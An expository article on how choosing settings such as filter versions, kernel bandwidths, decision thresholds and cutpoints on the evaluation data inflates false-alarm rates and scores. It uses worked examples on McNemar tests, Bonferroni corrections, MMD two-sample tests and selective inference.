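# False-alarm inflation from tuning kernels and thresholds on the evaluation data, compared with White's Reality Check

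## False alarms and what trying several settings does to them

A statistical test is a rule for deciding whether a result is larger than chance alone would easily produce. Every test has a stated false-alarm rate, commonly 5%, which holds only if the analyst fixed the details of the test without looking at the data. But analysts often try several versions of a model, a prompt or a detector on the same data, keep the version that did best, and test it as if it had been the only one. Chance findings then pass a 5% test more than 5% of the time. Statisticians have studied this problem, known as multiple comparisons, since at least the 1950s. In 2000 the econometrician Halbert White published the Reality Check for one common form of it, which tests whether the best of many candidates beats a fixed comparator. Researchers who tune the inner workings of their tests, such as the kernel (a function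 that scores how similar two data points are), have since developed their own corrections.

A *setting* is anything someone chooses before reporting a result, such as a kernel, a threshold, a prompt, a model variant, or a hyperparameter (a value that training does not learn, such as the learning rate). The *candidate set* is all the settings someone tried, including those left out of the report. The *evaluation data* are the data used to compute the reported result or run the reported test.

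### One comparison on 500 prompts

Suppose a company runs a filter that sorts prompts to a chatbot into harmful and harmless, and its engineers have built a new one. They run both filters on the same 500 prompts, whose correct labels they know. The old filter gets 430 right (86.0%) and the new one 448 (89.6%). The new filter may be better, or it may have scored higher on these particular prompts by chance.

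A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the default explanation that the analyst keeps unless there is evidence against it. Here, the null hypothesis is that the two filters are equally accurate on the whole stream of prompts from which the 500 came. A *test statistic* is a single number that measures the evidence against the null hypothesis. Both filters are right or both are wrong on 440 of the prompts, so those prompts don't help show which filter is better. Of the remaining 60, only the new filter is right on 39 and only the old one on 21. The test statistic is the number of wins for the new filter. If the null hypothesis is true, each of the 60 disagreements is a fair coin flip, so this number behaves like the number of heads in 60 flips. This is McNemar's exact test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used it to compare its Yiddish language model with a Llama model, word by word.

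Sixty fair coin flips give 30 heads on average, and 33 or 34 is not unusual. The chance of 36 or more is 7.7%, and the chance of 37 or more is 4.6%. An analyst who tolerates a false-alarm rate of at most 5% therefore rejects the null hypothesis only when the new filter wins more than 36 times. The number 36 is called the *critical value*. The new filter won 39 times, so the analyst rejects the null hypothesis.

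The *p-value* expresses the same comparison as the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. For 39 wins it is 1.4%, or 2.7% in a two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided results in favour of the old filter. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

Other statistics would also work. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the difference in average score between two models on the same questions, divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that difference. For the two filters this is 3.6 percentage points divided by about 1.5, or 2.3, which is above the conventional two-sided critical value of 1.96. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes a permutation test, which gets its critical value by randomly flipping the sign of each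 per-item difference, many times over, and recording how large the average difference becomes by chance. With right-or-wrong scores, this is equivalent to the coin flips described earlier.

The *Type I error rate* is the probability that a test rejects a null hypothesis that is true. In the example it is 4.6%, slightly under 5% because wins come in whole numbers. The rate describes the procedure, not any single verdict. If many companies each compared a new filter that was no better than the old one, about one in twenty would announce an improvement. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that an analyst could push the rate to zero by never rejecting anything. A test therefore also needs *power*, the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. If the new filter really wins 65% of its disagreements with the old one, a critical value of 36 gives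 a power of about 75%.

"False alarm" is the usual plain name for a Type I error, but it can mislead because the error is sometimes a false reassurance. In the filter example, a false rejection means the company adopts a filter that is no improvement. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, the null hypothesis is that a setting is unreliable, so a false rejection certifies an unreliable setting as safe to use.

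### False positives and thresholds in the detector itself

The filter also makes false alarms, but they are different from the test's. Suppose 300 of the 500 prompts are harmless and the new filter flags 15 of them. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items that a detector flags, is 5%. The test's Type I error rate is also about 5%, but this is a coincidence, because that rate is counted over imagined repetitions of the whole experiment, not over harmless prompts. If the filter's false-positive rate were 1% or 20%, a test with its critical value fixed in advance would still wrongly declare an improvement at most 5% of the time.

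The decision threshold and the critical value also need to be kept apart. Most filters give each prompt a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag it when the score passes a *decision threshold* such as 0.8. Moving this threshold changes which prompts the filter flags, and so how many disagreements it wins, whereas the critical value only sets how much evidence the analyst requires before calling the filter better. If engineers try several decision thresholds on the evaluation data and keep the one with the most wins, the critical value of 36 no longer gives a 5% test.

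### The best of several tries

Suppose the engineers built ten versions of the new filter, ran all ten on the 500 prompts, and reported only the best, which won 39 of its 60 disagreements with the old filter. Suppose also that every version disagrees with the old filter on 60 prompts and that none is really better. The reported count is then the largest of ten. The critical value of 36 came from the distribution of a single count, and the largest of ten exceeds it far more often than a single count does.

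How much more often takes only a few lines to work out when the tries are independent, meaning that the luck of one version has no bearing on the luck of another. Write α for the chance that a single useless version exceeds its critical value. The chance that it does not is 1 − α. The chance that none of k independent versions exceeds it is (1 − α) multiplied by itself k times. The best version exceeds the critical value whenever at least one version does, so

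P(the best of k exceeds the critical value) = 1 − (1 − α)^k.

If every candidate is useless and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at α = 0.05 is 23% for five tries, 40% for ten, 64% for twenty and above 99% for a hundred. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates this with a popular cartoon about jelly beans: anyone who tests enough colours for a link with acne will eventually find one with a p-value below 0.05.

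The same formula works for p-values. The engineers' 1.4% is a *naive p-value*, computed as if the selected version had been the only one tried. The chance that the best of ten useless, independent versions wins 39 or more disagreements is about 13%, which few people would count as evidence that the selected version is better.

*Overfitting Explained* (1997) traced overfitting in learning algorithms to this mismatch. Many algorithms build a model piece by piece, at each step picking the best of several components and testing whether to add it. The test uses the distribution for a single component, which understates how high the best of several will score by luck, so the algorithm adds components it should leave out. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) describes a simulation of the effect with pure noise. Each run had 20 random outcomes and a set of models, none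 with any predictive value. The simulation picked the "best" model by a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity, then applied an ordinary permutation test at the 5% level. Over 256 repetitions, the chosen model came out as significant more often as the number of candidates grew.

In principle, an analyst can correct for this by comparing the maximum with the distribution of the maximum. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) states the general rule that an analyst can use the same data to select a test statistic and to run the test, as long as the critical value accounts for the selection. For ten independent versions of the filter, the critical value would have to rise from 36 wins to 40.

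### Similar settings and the Bonferroni bound

Real candidates are seldom independent. Ten versions of a filter are tested on the same prompts against the same old filter, and they may share most of their code. With two candidates, each tested at level α, the chance of at least one false rejection is 2α minus the chance that both are falsely rejected, because 2α counts the double rejections twice. The more often the two false rejections occur together, the lower the chance of at least one.

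If the two candidates are identical, they always reject together, so the total false-alarm rate stays at 5%. If they are independent, both reject in only 0.25% of cases and the total is 9.75%. If they never reject together, the total is 10%. Similar settings fall between identical and independent ones. A filter with a decision threshold of 0.80 and the same filter at 0.81 might treat only three of the 500 prompts differently, so chance affects their results in nearly the same way, and the second try adds little to the chance of a false rejection. If the second rejects in 60% of the cases in which the first does, the total is 7%.

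A simulation in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), which concerns models trained on repeated measurements of the same people, gave false-alarm rates in this middle range. The usual procedure searched among candidate pipelines (complete recipes for preparing data and fitting a model) and then ran a permutation test on the winner alone. With no real signal in the data, that test rejected 10% of the time with four candidates and 24% with eight. Independent candidates would have given 19% and 34%. When the whole search was repeated on every shuffle of the data, the rates were 3.3% and 4.0%. The usual critical value had been too low by about 0.05, and repeating the search raised it by roughly that amount.

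For k candidates each tested at level α, the chance of at least one false rejection is at most kα, however the candidates depend on one another. This is the Bonferroni bound. It is reached when false rejections never coincide, because any overlap brings the chance below the sum. The Bonferroni correction tests each candidate at level α/k, which keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below α. It requires a complete count of the candidates but no knowledge of how they are related. If the candidates are known to be independent, the formula for the maximum allows a slightly higher level for each test, 0.51% instead of 0.50% for ten candidates when α is 5%, which makes no practical difference.

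The correction controls the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false rejection among all the hypotheses tested. The correction applies equally to someone who reports every comparison. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six language models on 1,497 shared questions. Ranking six models involves a claim about all 15 pairs, which is why Mandujano Reyes calls for a multiple-comparison correction in leaderboards and hyperparameter sweeps. Some procedures control the family-wise error rate only when every null hypothesis is true (weak control). Others, including Bonferroni, control it whichever hypotheses are true (strong control). Weak control is enough to claim that something in the candidate set is better than the old filter, but claiming that a particular version is better requires strong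 control.

Bonferroni's weakness is its price in power. Suppose one version of the filter really does win 65% of its 60 disagreements. The more companions it has in the candidate set, the harder it becomes to detect:

| Versions tried | Level for each test | Wins needed out of 60 | Chance of detecting the good version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 37 | 75% |
| 5 | 1% | 40 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 41 | 35% |
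| 20 | 0.25% | 42 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 44 | 11% |

This loss of power is nearly unavoidable when the hundred versions are unrelated. It is mostly unnecessary for a hundred decision thresholds spaced 0.01 apart, because together they carry only as much false-alarm risk as a handful of independent tries. Much of the later work on selection, including White's, aims to recover the lost power by estimating how the candidates' results are correlated.

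### The inflated score and the inflated error rate

Picking the setting with the best score also tends to make that score too optimistic. *Model selection*, a set of lecture slides from Georgia Tech, gives an example with two equally good models. If each model's estimated error is as likely to fall below its true error as above it, the smaller of the two estimates falls below the true error three times out of four. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, meaning that the best observed score tends to exceed the true performance of whatever achieved it. The slides for another course, *Introduction to Machine Learning*, describe a "learner" that guesses labels at random and has a hyperparameter that does nothing. Its true accuracy is 50%, but trying 100 values of the hyperparameter on 500 items gives a best accuracy of about 55.6% on average.

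The best of the ten useless filters would win about 36 of its 60 disagreements on average, an apparent gain of 2.4 percentage points when the true gain is zero. With 50,000 prompts instead of 500 and the same proportion of disagreements, the apparent gain would shrink to about 0.24 points. The chance of a false rejection would still be 40%, because the critical value shrinks at the same rate as the noise.

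False rejections and the winner's curse also need different corrections. A Bonferroni correction fixes the test but leaves the reported 89.6% as inflated as before, which matters to a company that needs the filter to reach, say, 89%. The winner's curse also occurs when no rejection can be false. If all ten versions are real improvements, the best score among them still tends to overstate the winner's accuracy.

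### Why held-out data stop being held out

The standard defence against both harms in machine learning is to hold some data back. Researchers fit a model on *training data*, compare settings on *validation data*, and measure the final choice on *test data*. Benchmarks depend on this separation. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes it as one simple trick, in which researchers may do anything with the training set and then rank the models on the test set. Sheldon (2014), in *Methodology*, reproduces a textbook's advice to split the data roughly 50/25/25 when they are plentiful, and to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

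The defence works because the test data play no part in choosing the filter. Suppose the engineers pick the best of ten filters, or of ten thousand, on one set of prompts and then compare it with the old filter on fresh prompts. They test only one candidate on the fresh prompts, so the critical value for a single test is correct and the score is free of the winner's curse. However, splitting the data reduces the test's power. If the engineers split their 500 prompts in half, the test half holds only about 30 disagreements, and the power to detect a filter that wins 65% of them drops from 75% to about 50%.

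The test result is reliable only if the engineers use the test data once. If they look at the result, adjust the filter and test again, the final score is the best of several on that set and has the full upward bias of a maximum. The test prompts have then influenced the choice of model, even though no model was trained on them. In the terms of *Model selection*, data that affect a choice have become validation data, whatever their label. The same slides call training data "totally contaminated", validation data "slightly contaminated" and test data clean only under strict discipline. The contamination can be hard to see. In one of the slides' puzzles, the makers of a stock-price predictor rescaled the entire price history before splitting it at random into training and test parts, so the test days affected the training inputs. The slides also count models that other people have tried on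 the same data, and even models that the analyst only considered, as part of the selection.

This kind of reuse is common, partly because many benchmark organisers withhold the official test labels. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known cases. Researchers using the image collection ImageNet tune and report on its validation images. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the developers of the language model BERT searched for the settings that performed best on the development split. The developers of its successor, RoBERTa, kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on that split and reported results on it too. Fregonara and colleagues distinguish *validation-tuning*, which picks the setting with the best validation score, from *test-tuning*, which picks the one with the best test score. When both choose from the same trained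 models, the test-tuned choice can never have the lower test score, because test-tuning picks the model with the highest one.

People disagree about how much harm tuning on the test set does. In theory, a hyperparameter chosen on the test set is no different from a parameter trained on it, and some people regard the practice as close to fraud. But researchers usually compare only a handful of configurations, while training adjusts thousands or millions of parameters. Fregonara and colleagues tried 30 configurations per search and found that this inflated the score, but often only slightly compared with other sources of noise.

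## Choosing a kernel on the data being tested

Like the filter in the earlier example, a test can have settings, and choosing them on the evaluation data inflates the false-alarm rate in the same way. A well-studied case is the kernel *two-sample test*, which checks whether two collections of data come from the same distribution. Medical researchers might use it to compare treated and untreated patients, and others have used it to detect machine-written text. The user has to choose a kernel, and with a poor one the test misses real differences.

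### MMD and the permutation test

The null hypothesis is that the two distributions, P and Q, are identical. The most common kernel is the Gaussian, which scores the similarity of two points a and b as

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²)),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the points and σ is the bandwidth. Identical points score 1, points one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and points three bandwidths apart score 0.01.

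The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares the similarity of points within each distribution to the similarity of points across the two. If X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q, then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where E means the average over all possible draws. With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero exactly when P and Q are the same. Given m points from each distribution, the standard estimate averages over all pairs i ≠ j:

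estimate of MMD² = 1/(m(m − 1)) × Σ [k(x_i, x_j) + k(y_i, y_j) − k(x_i, y_j) − k(y_i, x_j)].

The bandwidth determines which differences the test can detect. Suppose the data are the positions of houses in two regions, each with nine villages in the same places on a three-by-three grid. The villages stretch north to south in one region and east to west in the other. With a bandwidth about the width of a village, the kernel mostly compares close neighbours, which lie in different directions in the two regions, so MMD is clearly above zero. With a bandwidth much wider than the map, MMD² is approximately the squared distance between the two average positions, divided by the squared bandwidth. The average positions are the same here, so the test detects almost nothing. With a bandwidth of a few metres, the kernel is close to zero for nearly every pair of houses, and the estimate depends on the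 few houses that happen to stand side by side. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) explains that any Gaussian bandwidth will eventually reveal any difference given enough data, but at a realistic sample size some bandwidths have much more power than others.

The test also needs a critical value. No table can supply one, because the distribution of the estimate under the null hypothesis depends on the kernel and on the unknown P. The permutation test avoids this problem. If P and Q are the same, the pooled sample is *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering the points leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) sets out. Which region a house came from is then an arbitrary label. The analyst shuffles the labels, say 999 times, and recomputes MMD after each shuffle. The p-value is

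p = (1 + number of shuffles with a value at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

At the 5% level, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the observed value is among the 50 largest of the 1,000. If the kernel was fixed in advance, this rule keeps the Type I error rate at or below 5% for any sample size, even though 999 random shuffles are a tiny fraction of those possible. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) describes this guarantee as the main appeal of permutation tests.

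### How the naive choice goes wrong

An analyst who does not know the right bandwidth might proceed as follows:

1. Estimate MMD² at each of ten bandwidths.
2. Divide each estimate by its estimated standard deviation.
3. Keep the bandwidth with the largest result.
4. Run the permutation test on the same data, with that bandwidth fixed.

The error is in the fourth step. The first three are a sensible way to look for a powerful test, because raw MMD values are not comparable across bandwidths, and in large samples the kernel with the highest ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation gives nearly the highest power.

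Under the null hypothesis, the houses are still exchangeable, but the permutation test also requires the 1,000 *statistics* to be exchangeable, so that the observed one is equally likely to take any rank. This holds if the analyst computes every statistic by the same procedure. Here the observed statistic is the largest of ten, while every shuffled statistic uses only the bandwidth that gave that largest value on the true labels. Some shuffles would have produced a larger value at another bandwidth, so fixing the bandwidth can only lower the shuffled values compared with picking the best bandwidth for each shuffle. If the test uses the standardised value from step 2, the naive p-value is never larger than the correct one.

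Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Meta Two-Sample Testing* that a test tuned this way will reject a true null hypothesis "far too often". *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* tested a similar procedure that chooses the best weighted combination of kernels, instead of a single bandwidth, and then uses the ordinary critical value. The experiments drew both samples from the same distribution, using three kinds of data and sets of one, two and six kernels. Of the four methods compared, only this naive one exceeded the 5% false-alarm rate. The paper plots the excess without giving numbers, but its theory allows a calculation. Under the null hypothesis, each kernel's standardised statistic is approximately standard normal, and a one-sided 5% test rejects above 1.645. If six such statistics are uncorrelated, the largest exceeds 1.645 in 26% of cases. The best combination with non-negative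 weights exceeds it in about 43% of cases, and the best combination with weights of either sign does so in 84%.

Neighbouring bandwidths give strongly correlated statistics, so picking the best from a fine grid usually gives a false-alarm rate below the 26% for uncorrelated kernels. The 84% rate for unrestricted weights does not fall in the same way, because such weights can amplify even small differences between similar kernels.

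The simulation in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* involved the same mistake, with prediction pipelines instead of kernels. Picking the best of eight pipelines and then treating it as fixed gave a 24% false-alarm rate. The simulation had 40 participants and only 25 to 30 runs per condition. A rate of 24% is six rejections in 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 45%. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the inflation is real, but not of its exact size.

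### A bandwidth that ignores the labels

The simplest valid choice is the *median heuristic*, which sets the bandwidth to the median pairwise distance in the pooled sample. Shuffling the labels does not move any points, so the median is the same in every shuffle. The permutation test then works as if the analyst had fixed the bandwidth in advance, and all the data remain available for testing.

However, the median distance may be unrelated to the scale of the difference. In the village example, eight out of nine pairs of houses are in different villages, so the median distance is about one and a half times the spacing between villages, which is too coarse to show which way each village stretches. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* built a data set of this kind and found low power when the only kernels were a Gaussian with the median bandwidth and a linear kernel. *B-tests* (2013),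 which used a similar grid of clusters, calls the median a standard choice but an arbitrary one for such data.

The median rule can also fail in high dimensions. Li (2025), in *Data-Driven Tuning in Kernel Specification Tests*, examined a related kernel test, which checks whether a regression model has the right form. With 20 input variables, that test had almost no power under the median rule.

An analyst who tries bandwidths of half, one and two times the median and reports the best result is again using the naive procedure, with three candidates.

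### Repeating the choice in every shuffle

The analyst can also keep the search and include it in the permutation test. For each of 999 shuffles, the analyst computes the standardised MMD at all ten bandwidths and records the largest, then compares the observed maximum with these 999 maxima. Under the null hypothesis, the observed maximum is equally likely to take any rank among them. The same reasoning applies to any statistic. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020), on kernel independence tests, notes that its proofs work for any function of the data set. *A likelihood-based coefficient for biomedical independence testing* (2026) proves the result for a statistic maximised over a grid of bandwidths. White's Reality Check also compares a maximum with the distribution of the maximum, though it does not shuffle labels.

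Accounting for the choice of bandwidth raises the critical value, which lowers the test's power. Suppose the difference between P and Q shifts the statistic by 2.5 standard deviations at the best bandwidth. With that bandwidth fixed in advance, the test has a critical value of 1.645 and a power of about 80%. If the analyst chooses between two bandwidths with uncorrelated statistics, the critical value rises to 1.95 and the power falls to about 71%. With ten uncorrelated bandwidths, the power falls to about 50%. With ten nearly identical bandwidths, the test loses almost no power, because the shuffles reproduce the correlations between them. The analyst does not have to estimate those correlations separately or use the Bonferroni correction, which assumes the worst case.

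A grid of Gaussian kernels requires only modest computation. The similarity of two houses does not depend on their labels, so the analyst can compute all the similarities once per bandwidth and reuse them in every shuffle. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) points out that if the kernel contains a neural network, the analyst would have to retrain the network on each set of shuffled labels. With 999 shuffles, that means training it 999 more times.

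Every step that uses the labels must be repeated after each shuffle, including some that are easy to overlook. For example, *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* divides its participants into groups with similar proportions of positive cases, which requires knowing who is positive, so it redraws the groups after every shuffle. The method cannot correct for choices the analyst made earlier, after seeing results on the same data.

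### Splitting the sample

Data splitting, the standard defence in machine learning, avoids retraining. The analyst picks the kernel on one part of the data and runs the permutation test on the rest. According to *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, Arthur Gretton and colleagues were the first to tune a kernel two-sample test for power, in 2012, and they split the data to do it. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* extended the approach to kernels that compare features extracted by a neural network. It trains the network to maximise

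(estimate of MMD²) / √(estimated variance + λ),

where λ is a small constant that keeps the ratio stable when the estimated variance is close to zero. The method is still in use. Sajadi (2026), in *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error*, splits the sample in order to choose a kernel for an independence test while keeping the permutation test exact.

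As with the filters, the smaller test sample reduces power. For the simplest MMD estimates, the expected standardised statistic grows with the square root of the number of test points. If the analyst uses half the data to choose the kernel, the shift of 2.5 standard deviations shrinks to 1.77 and power falls from 80% to about 55%, even if the choice is perfect. If the analyst uses only a tenth, power is about 77%, but a tenth may be too little to find a good kernel.

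No split is best for every problem. One experiment in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* compared two normal distributions that differed only in their spread. With a single kernel there was nothing to choose, so any data set aside for selection was wasted. With six kernels, using 10% of the data for selection was too little and 80% was too much. Li recommends 15–20% for specification tests. *Exponentially Consistent Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2018) tried 25% and 50% on a toy problem and found that the number of test points mattered more than the choice of kernel. A theorem of Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotically Optimal One- and Two-Sample Testing with Kernels*, is consistent with this for very large samples. It shows that the chance of missing a difference shrinks exponentially as the data grow, at the same rate for a broad class of kernels that includes the Gaussian.

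The result also depends on the random split. Yamada, Umezu and colleagues (2016), in *Post Selection Inference with Kernels*, list this among the drawbacks of splitting, because a different split can lead to a different selection.

When data are scarce, both parts may be too small. Liu and colleagues used 100 images to choose a kernel for distinguishing CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to replicate it. They compared a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth was tuned, a neural-network kernel, and a weighted combination of kernels already trained on related tasks. The table gives the share of tests that detected the difference at the 5% level.

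| Kernel | 200 test images | 500 test images | 900 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, tuned bandwidth | 9% | 14% | 28% |
| Neural network | 10% | 22% | 42% |
| Combination trained on related tasks | 28% | 73% | 97% |

The combination did so much better because most of the learning used other data, and the 100 images were needed only to set the weights. The false-alarm rate stays correct because none of the test images influenced the kernel, but the approach only helps if suitable related data exist.

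### Conditioning on the choice

*Selective inference* uses all the data for both choosing and testing, and changes the critical value to allow for the choice. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* starts from a simple identity. Let A_i be the event that kernel i wins the selection. If the null hypothesis is true, then

P(reject) = Σ P(the test with kernel i rejects, given A_i) × P(A_i).

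The overall false-alarm probability stays at or below 5% if each kernel's test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm given that the kernel was selected. The naive procedure instead limits the probability that each kernel's test gives a false alarm whether or not the kernel was selected. With data splitting, the two probabilities are equal because the selection is independent of the test data.

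The conditional distribution has a simple form when the statistics are jointly normal. If one of two uncorrelated kernels wins and the other scored 1, the winner's score under the null hypothesis follows a normal distribution with everything below 1 cut off, and its critical value is 2.41. The critical value is 1.96 if the loser scored 0 and 3.05 if it scored 2. Repeating the selection in every shuffle would give a critical value of about 1.95 in all three cases. Selective inference therefore makes significance hard to reach when two kernels do almost equally well. A winner with 2.5 and a runner-up with 2 would not be significant, although both scores would pass a single test. The paper suggests this may be why splitting beat selective inference for picking one kernel out of two in one of its experiments with handwritten digits.

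The paper's preferred method learns a weighted combination of kernels instead of picking one, and conditions the test on which kernels receive a non-zero weight. In the paper's main experiments, this method had at least as much power as data splitting, whatever share of the data went to selection.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite with kernels trained on related tasks. They compared splitting, with 10 samples for choosing the weights and 200 for testing, against selective inference on all 210. Splitting detected the difference 79% of the time and selective inference 6%, barely more than the false-alarm rate.

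The two results are compatible because the splitting methods used different MMD estimates. Selective inference needs statistics that are approximately normal under the null hypothesis, and the usual MMD estimate, which averages over all pairs of points, is not. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* therefore used a "linear-time" estimate, which uses each point only once and is much noisier, for both selective inference and splitting. Liu and colleagues used all pairs for splitting. Their control experiment suggests that the choice of kernel weights had little effect on the outcome, since equal weights, with no selection, reached 78%. Selective inference made better use of the data when both methods used the linear-time estimate, but in this setting that estimate reduced power far more than splitting did. The linear-time estimate makes more sense when data are plentiful and computing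 time is limited.

### Combining bandwidths

MMDAgg, by Schrab and colleagues, avoids choosing a single bandwidth by running a separate test at each one and rejecting the null hypothesis if any test rejects. Each test has to be stricter to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. MMDAgg uses simulated null data to estimate how often at least one test rejects, and searches for the most lenient levels that keep that rate at 5%. When the bandwidths are similar, their tests tend to reject together, so each can run at a more lenient level than Bonferroni would allow. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses MMDAgg as a comparison method, with two separate sets of 1,999 resamples and 50 search steps.

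MMD-FUSE, by Biggs and colleagues, merges the estimates into one number before testing. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) gives the basic statistic as

FUSE = (1/λ) × log(average over kernels of exp(λ × estimate of MMD²)).

This is a soft maximum, which approaches the average of the estimates when λ is very small and their maximum when λ is very large. For three kernels with estimates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, λ = 100 gives 0.049, between the average of 0.03 and the maximum of 0.06. The analyst recomputes the whole statistic in every shuffle, which keeps the permutation test valid just as repeating the selection does. The paper gives two arguments against the plain maximum. It can only grow as the analyst adds kernels, even irrelevant ones, and estimates from different bandwidths can differ greatly in scale, so one kernel may dominate for that reason alone.

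*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) accounts for both scale and overlap by weighting the estimates according to their variances and correlations. In its simulations, the combined test had more power than a single-kernel test whose bandwidth was optimised on twice as much data. A combined test can have more power than a test with even a well-chosen single bandwidth when P and Q differ at several scales.

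Adding kernels does not always help. In *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) combined 20 kernels on a grid-of-clusters data set and found that some random subsets of five did better than the full set. A second experiment, with four kernels, suggests that a good combination needs kernels that are both powerful and different from one another. Kernel 2 was stronger than kernel 3 on its own, but kernel 1 worked better with kernel 3 than with kernel 2, because kernels 1 and 2 picked up much the same information. Kernel 4 differed most from kernel 1 but was too weak to be useful alongside it.

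This matters most when an algorithm learns the kernels, because maximising power for several at once tends to produce near-copies. Zhou and colleagues put the estimates into a vector U and maximise

T = n² × Uᵀ Σ⁻¹ U,

where n is the sample size and Σ is the estimated covariance matrix of the rescaled estimates under the null hypothesis. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ discounts information that the kernels share, so a near-copy adds little to T. A further selection step then drops kernels that performed poorly in training, with a correction for that selection. Zhou and colleagues report higher power than existing methods on a range of benchmarks for both two-sample and independence tests. They still learn the kernels on one part of the data and test on the other, and they accept the loss of sample size in return for kernels that fit the problem better than a fixed grid of bandwidths would.

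## Choosing a detector's decision threshold on the evaluation data

A decision threshold is a setting of the detector, not of the statistical test, but choosing it on the evaluation data can still mislead in two separate ways. If an analyst picks the threshold that best separates harmful from harmless prompts, then tests on the same data whether the two groups differ at that threshold, the test has an inflated Type I error rate, just like a test with a tuned kernel. The second problem arises if an engineer lowers the threshold until the filter flags 1% of the harmless evaluation prompts, then reports a false-positive rate of 1%. This involves no hypothesis test, so no Type I error rate is inflated, but the reported figure only repeats the target, and the true rate may be well above it.

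### Testing two groups at their best cutpoint

Medical statisticians know this inflation as the problem of "optimal" cutpoints. Doctors often use a measurement to divide patients into two groups, high and low, and ask whether one group fares worse. The dividing value, or cutpoint, works like a decision threshold. When a measurement has no accepted cutpoint, some researchers try every possible one and report the smallest p-value. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) called this the minimum P-value method in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*.

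In 1982, Miller and Siegmund studied how searching over cutpoints affects a comparison of two samples. Each cutpoint gives a table of four counts, the numbers of observations above and below it in each sample. The chi-square statistic measures how far these counts depart from those expected if the two distributions were equal. For a cutpoint fixed in advance, the 5% critical value is 3.84. Miller and Siegmund showed that this value is too low for the largest statistic over all cutpoints, and tabulated the correct values for large samples.

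As the cutpoint moves up through the data, the difference between the two samples' shares below it traces a random path that starts at zero, when nobody is below the cutpoint, and returns to zero when everybody is. Under the null hypothesis, this path behaves in large samples like a Brownian bridge, the standard model of a random path fixed at both ends. The square root of the chi-square statistic at each cutpoint is the path's absolute height divided by its standard deviation there. The distribution of the maximum statistic therefore depends on how much of the range the analyst searches, but not on the sample size or what is measured.

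Neighbouring cutpoints give similar statistics, with a correlation of 0.82 between the standardised statistics at the median and the 60th percentile. The correlation falls much faster near the ends, where moving a few patients changes the smaller group a lot, and is only 0.70 between the 1st and 2nd percentiles. Researchers therefore usually exclude cutpoints that fall within the outermost share ε of patients at each end. Without such a limit, the maximum statistic would keep growing with the sample size.

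Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, give a correction for the smallest p-value that builds on Miller and Siegmund's result:

corrected p = φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × log((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4φ(z)/z,

where z is the normal score that corresponds to the smallest p-value in a two-sided test, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. If the search leaves out 10% of patients at each end, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0023 to be significant at the 5% level. The chi-square statistic has to exceed about 9.3 instead of 3.84.

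Holländer and colleagues also measured the inflation, using data on 109 breast-cancer patients in Freiburg. They shuffled the share of tumour cells copying their DNA among the patients, which removes any real link with survival, and searched the middle 80% of the values for the best cutpoint. In 100 repetitions, the standard test for comparing survival was significant at the 5% level 44 times without the correction and five times with it. In a larger simulation of 1,000 data sets, each with 100 patients and no true effect, the ordinary 95% confidence interval at the best cutpoint excluded the true value in 40.5% of cases. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give about the same rate, although the search covers about 80 overlapping cutpoints.

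On the unshuffled data, the best cutpoint had a p-value of 0.007, which rose to 0.12 after correction. Patients above the cutpoint appeared to have 2.4 times the risk of those below, but the search inflates this estimate too, an effect called the winner's curse. In the shuffled data, none of the 100 estimates was near zero effect, because a search for the best separation always finds some. Holländer and colleagues therefore shrank the estimate to 2.1. They also recomputed the confidence interval with the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples of patients from the original ones, with replacement, and repeats the cutpoint search in each. This widened the interval for the relative risk from 1.3–4.4 to 0.7–6.0.

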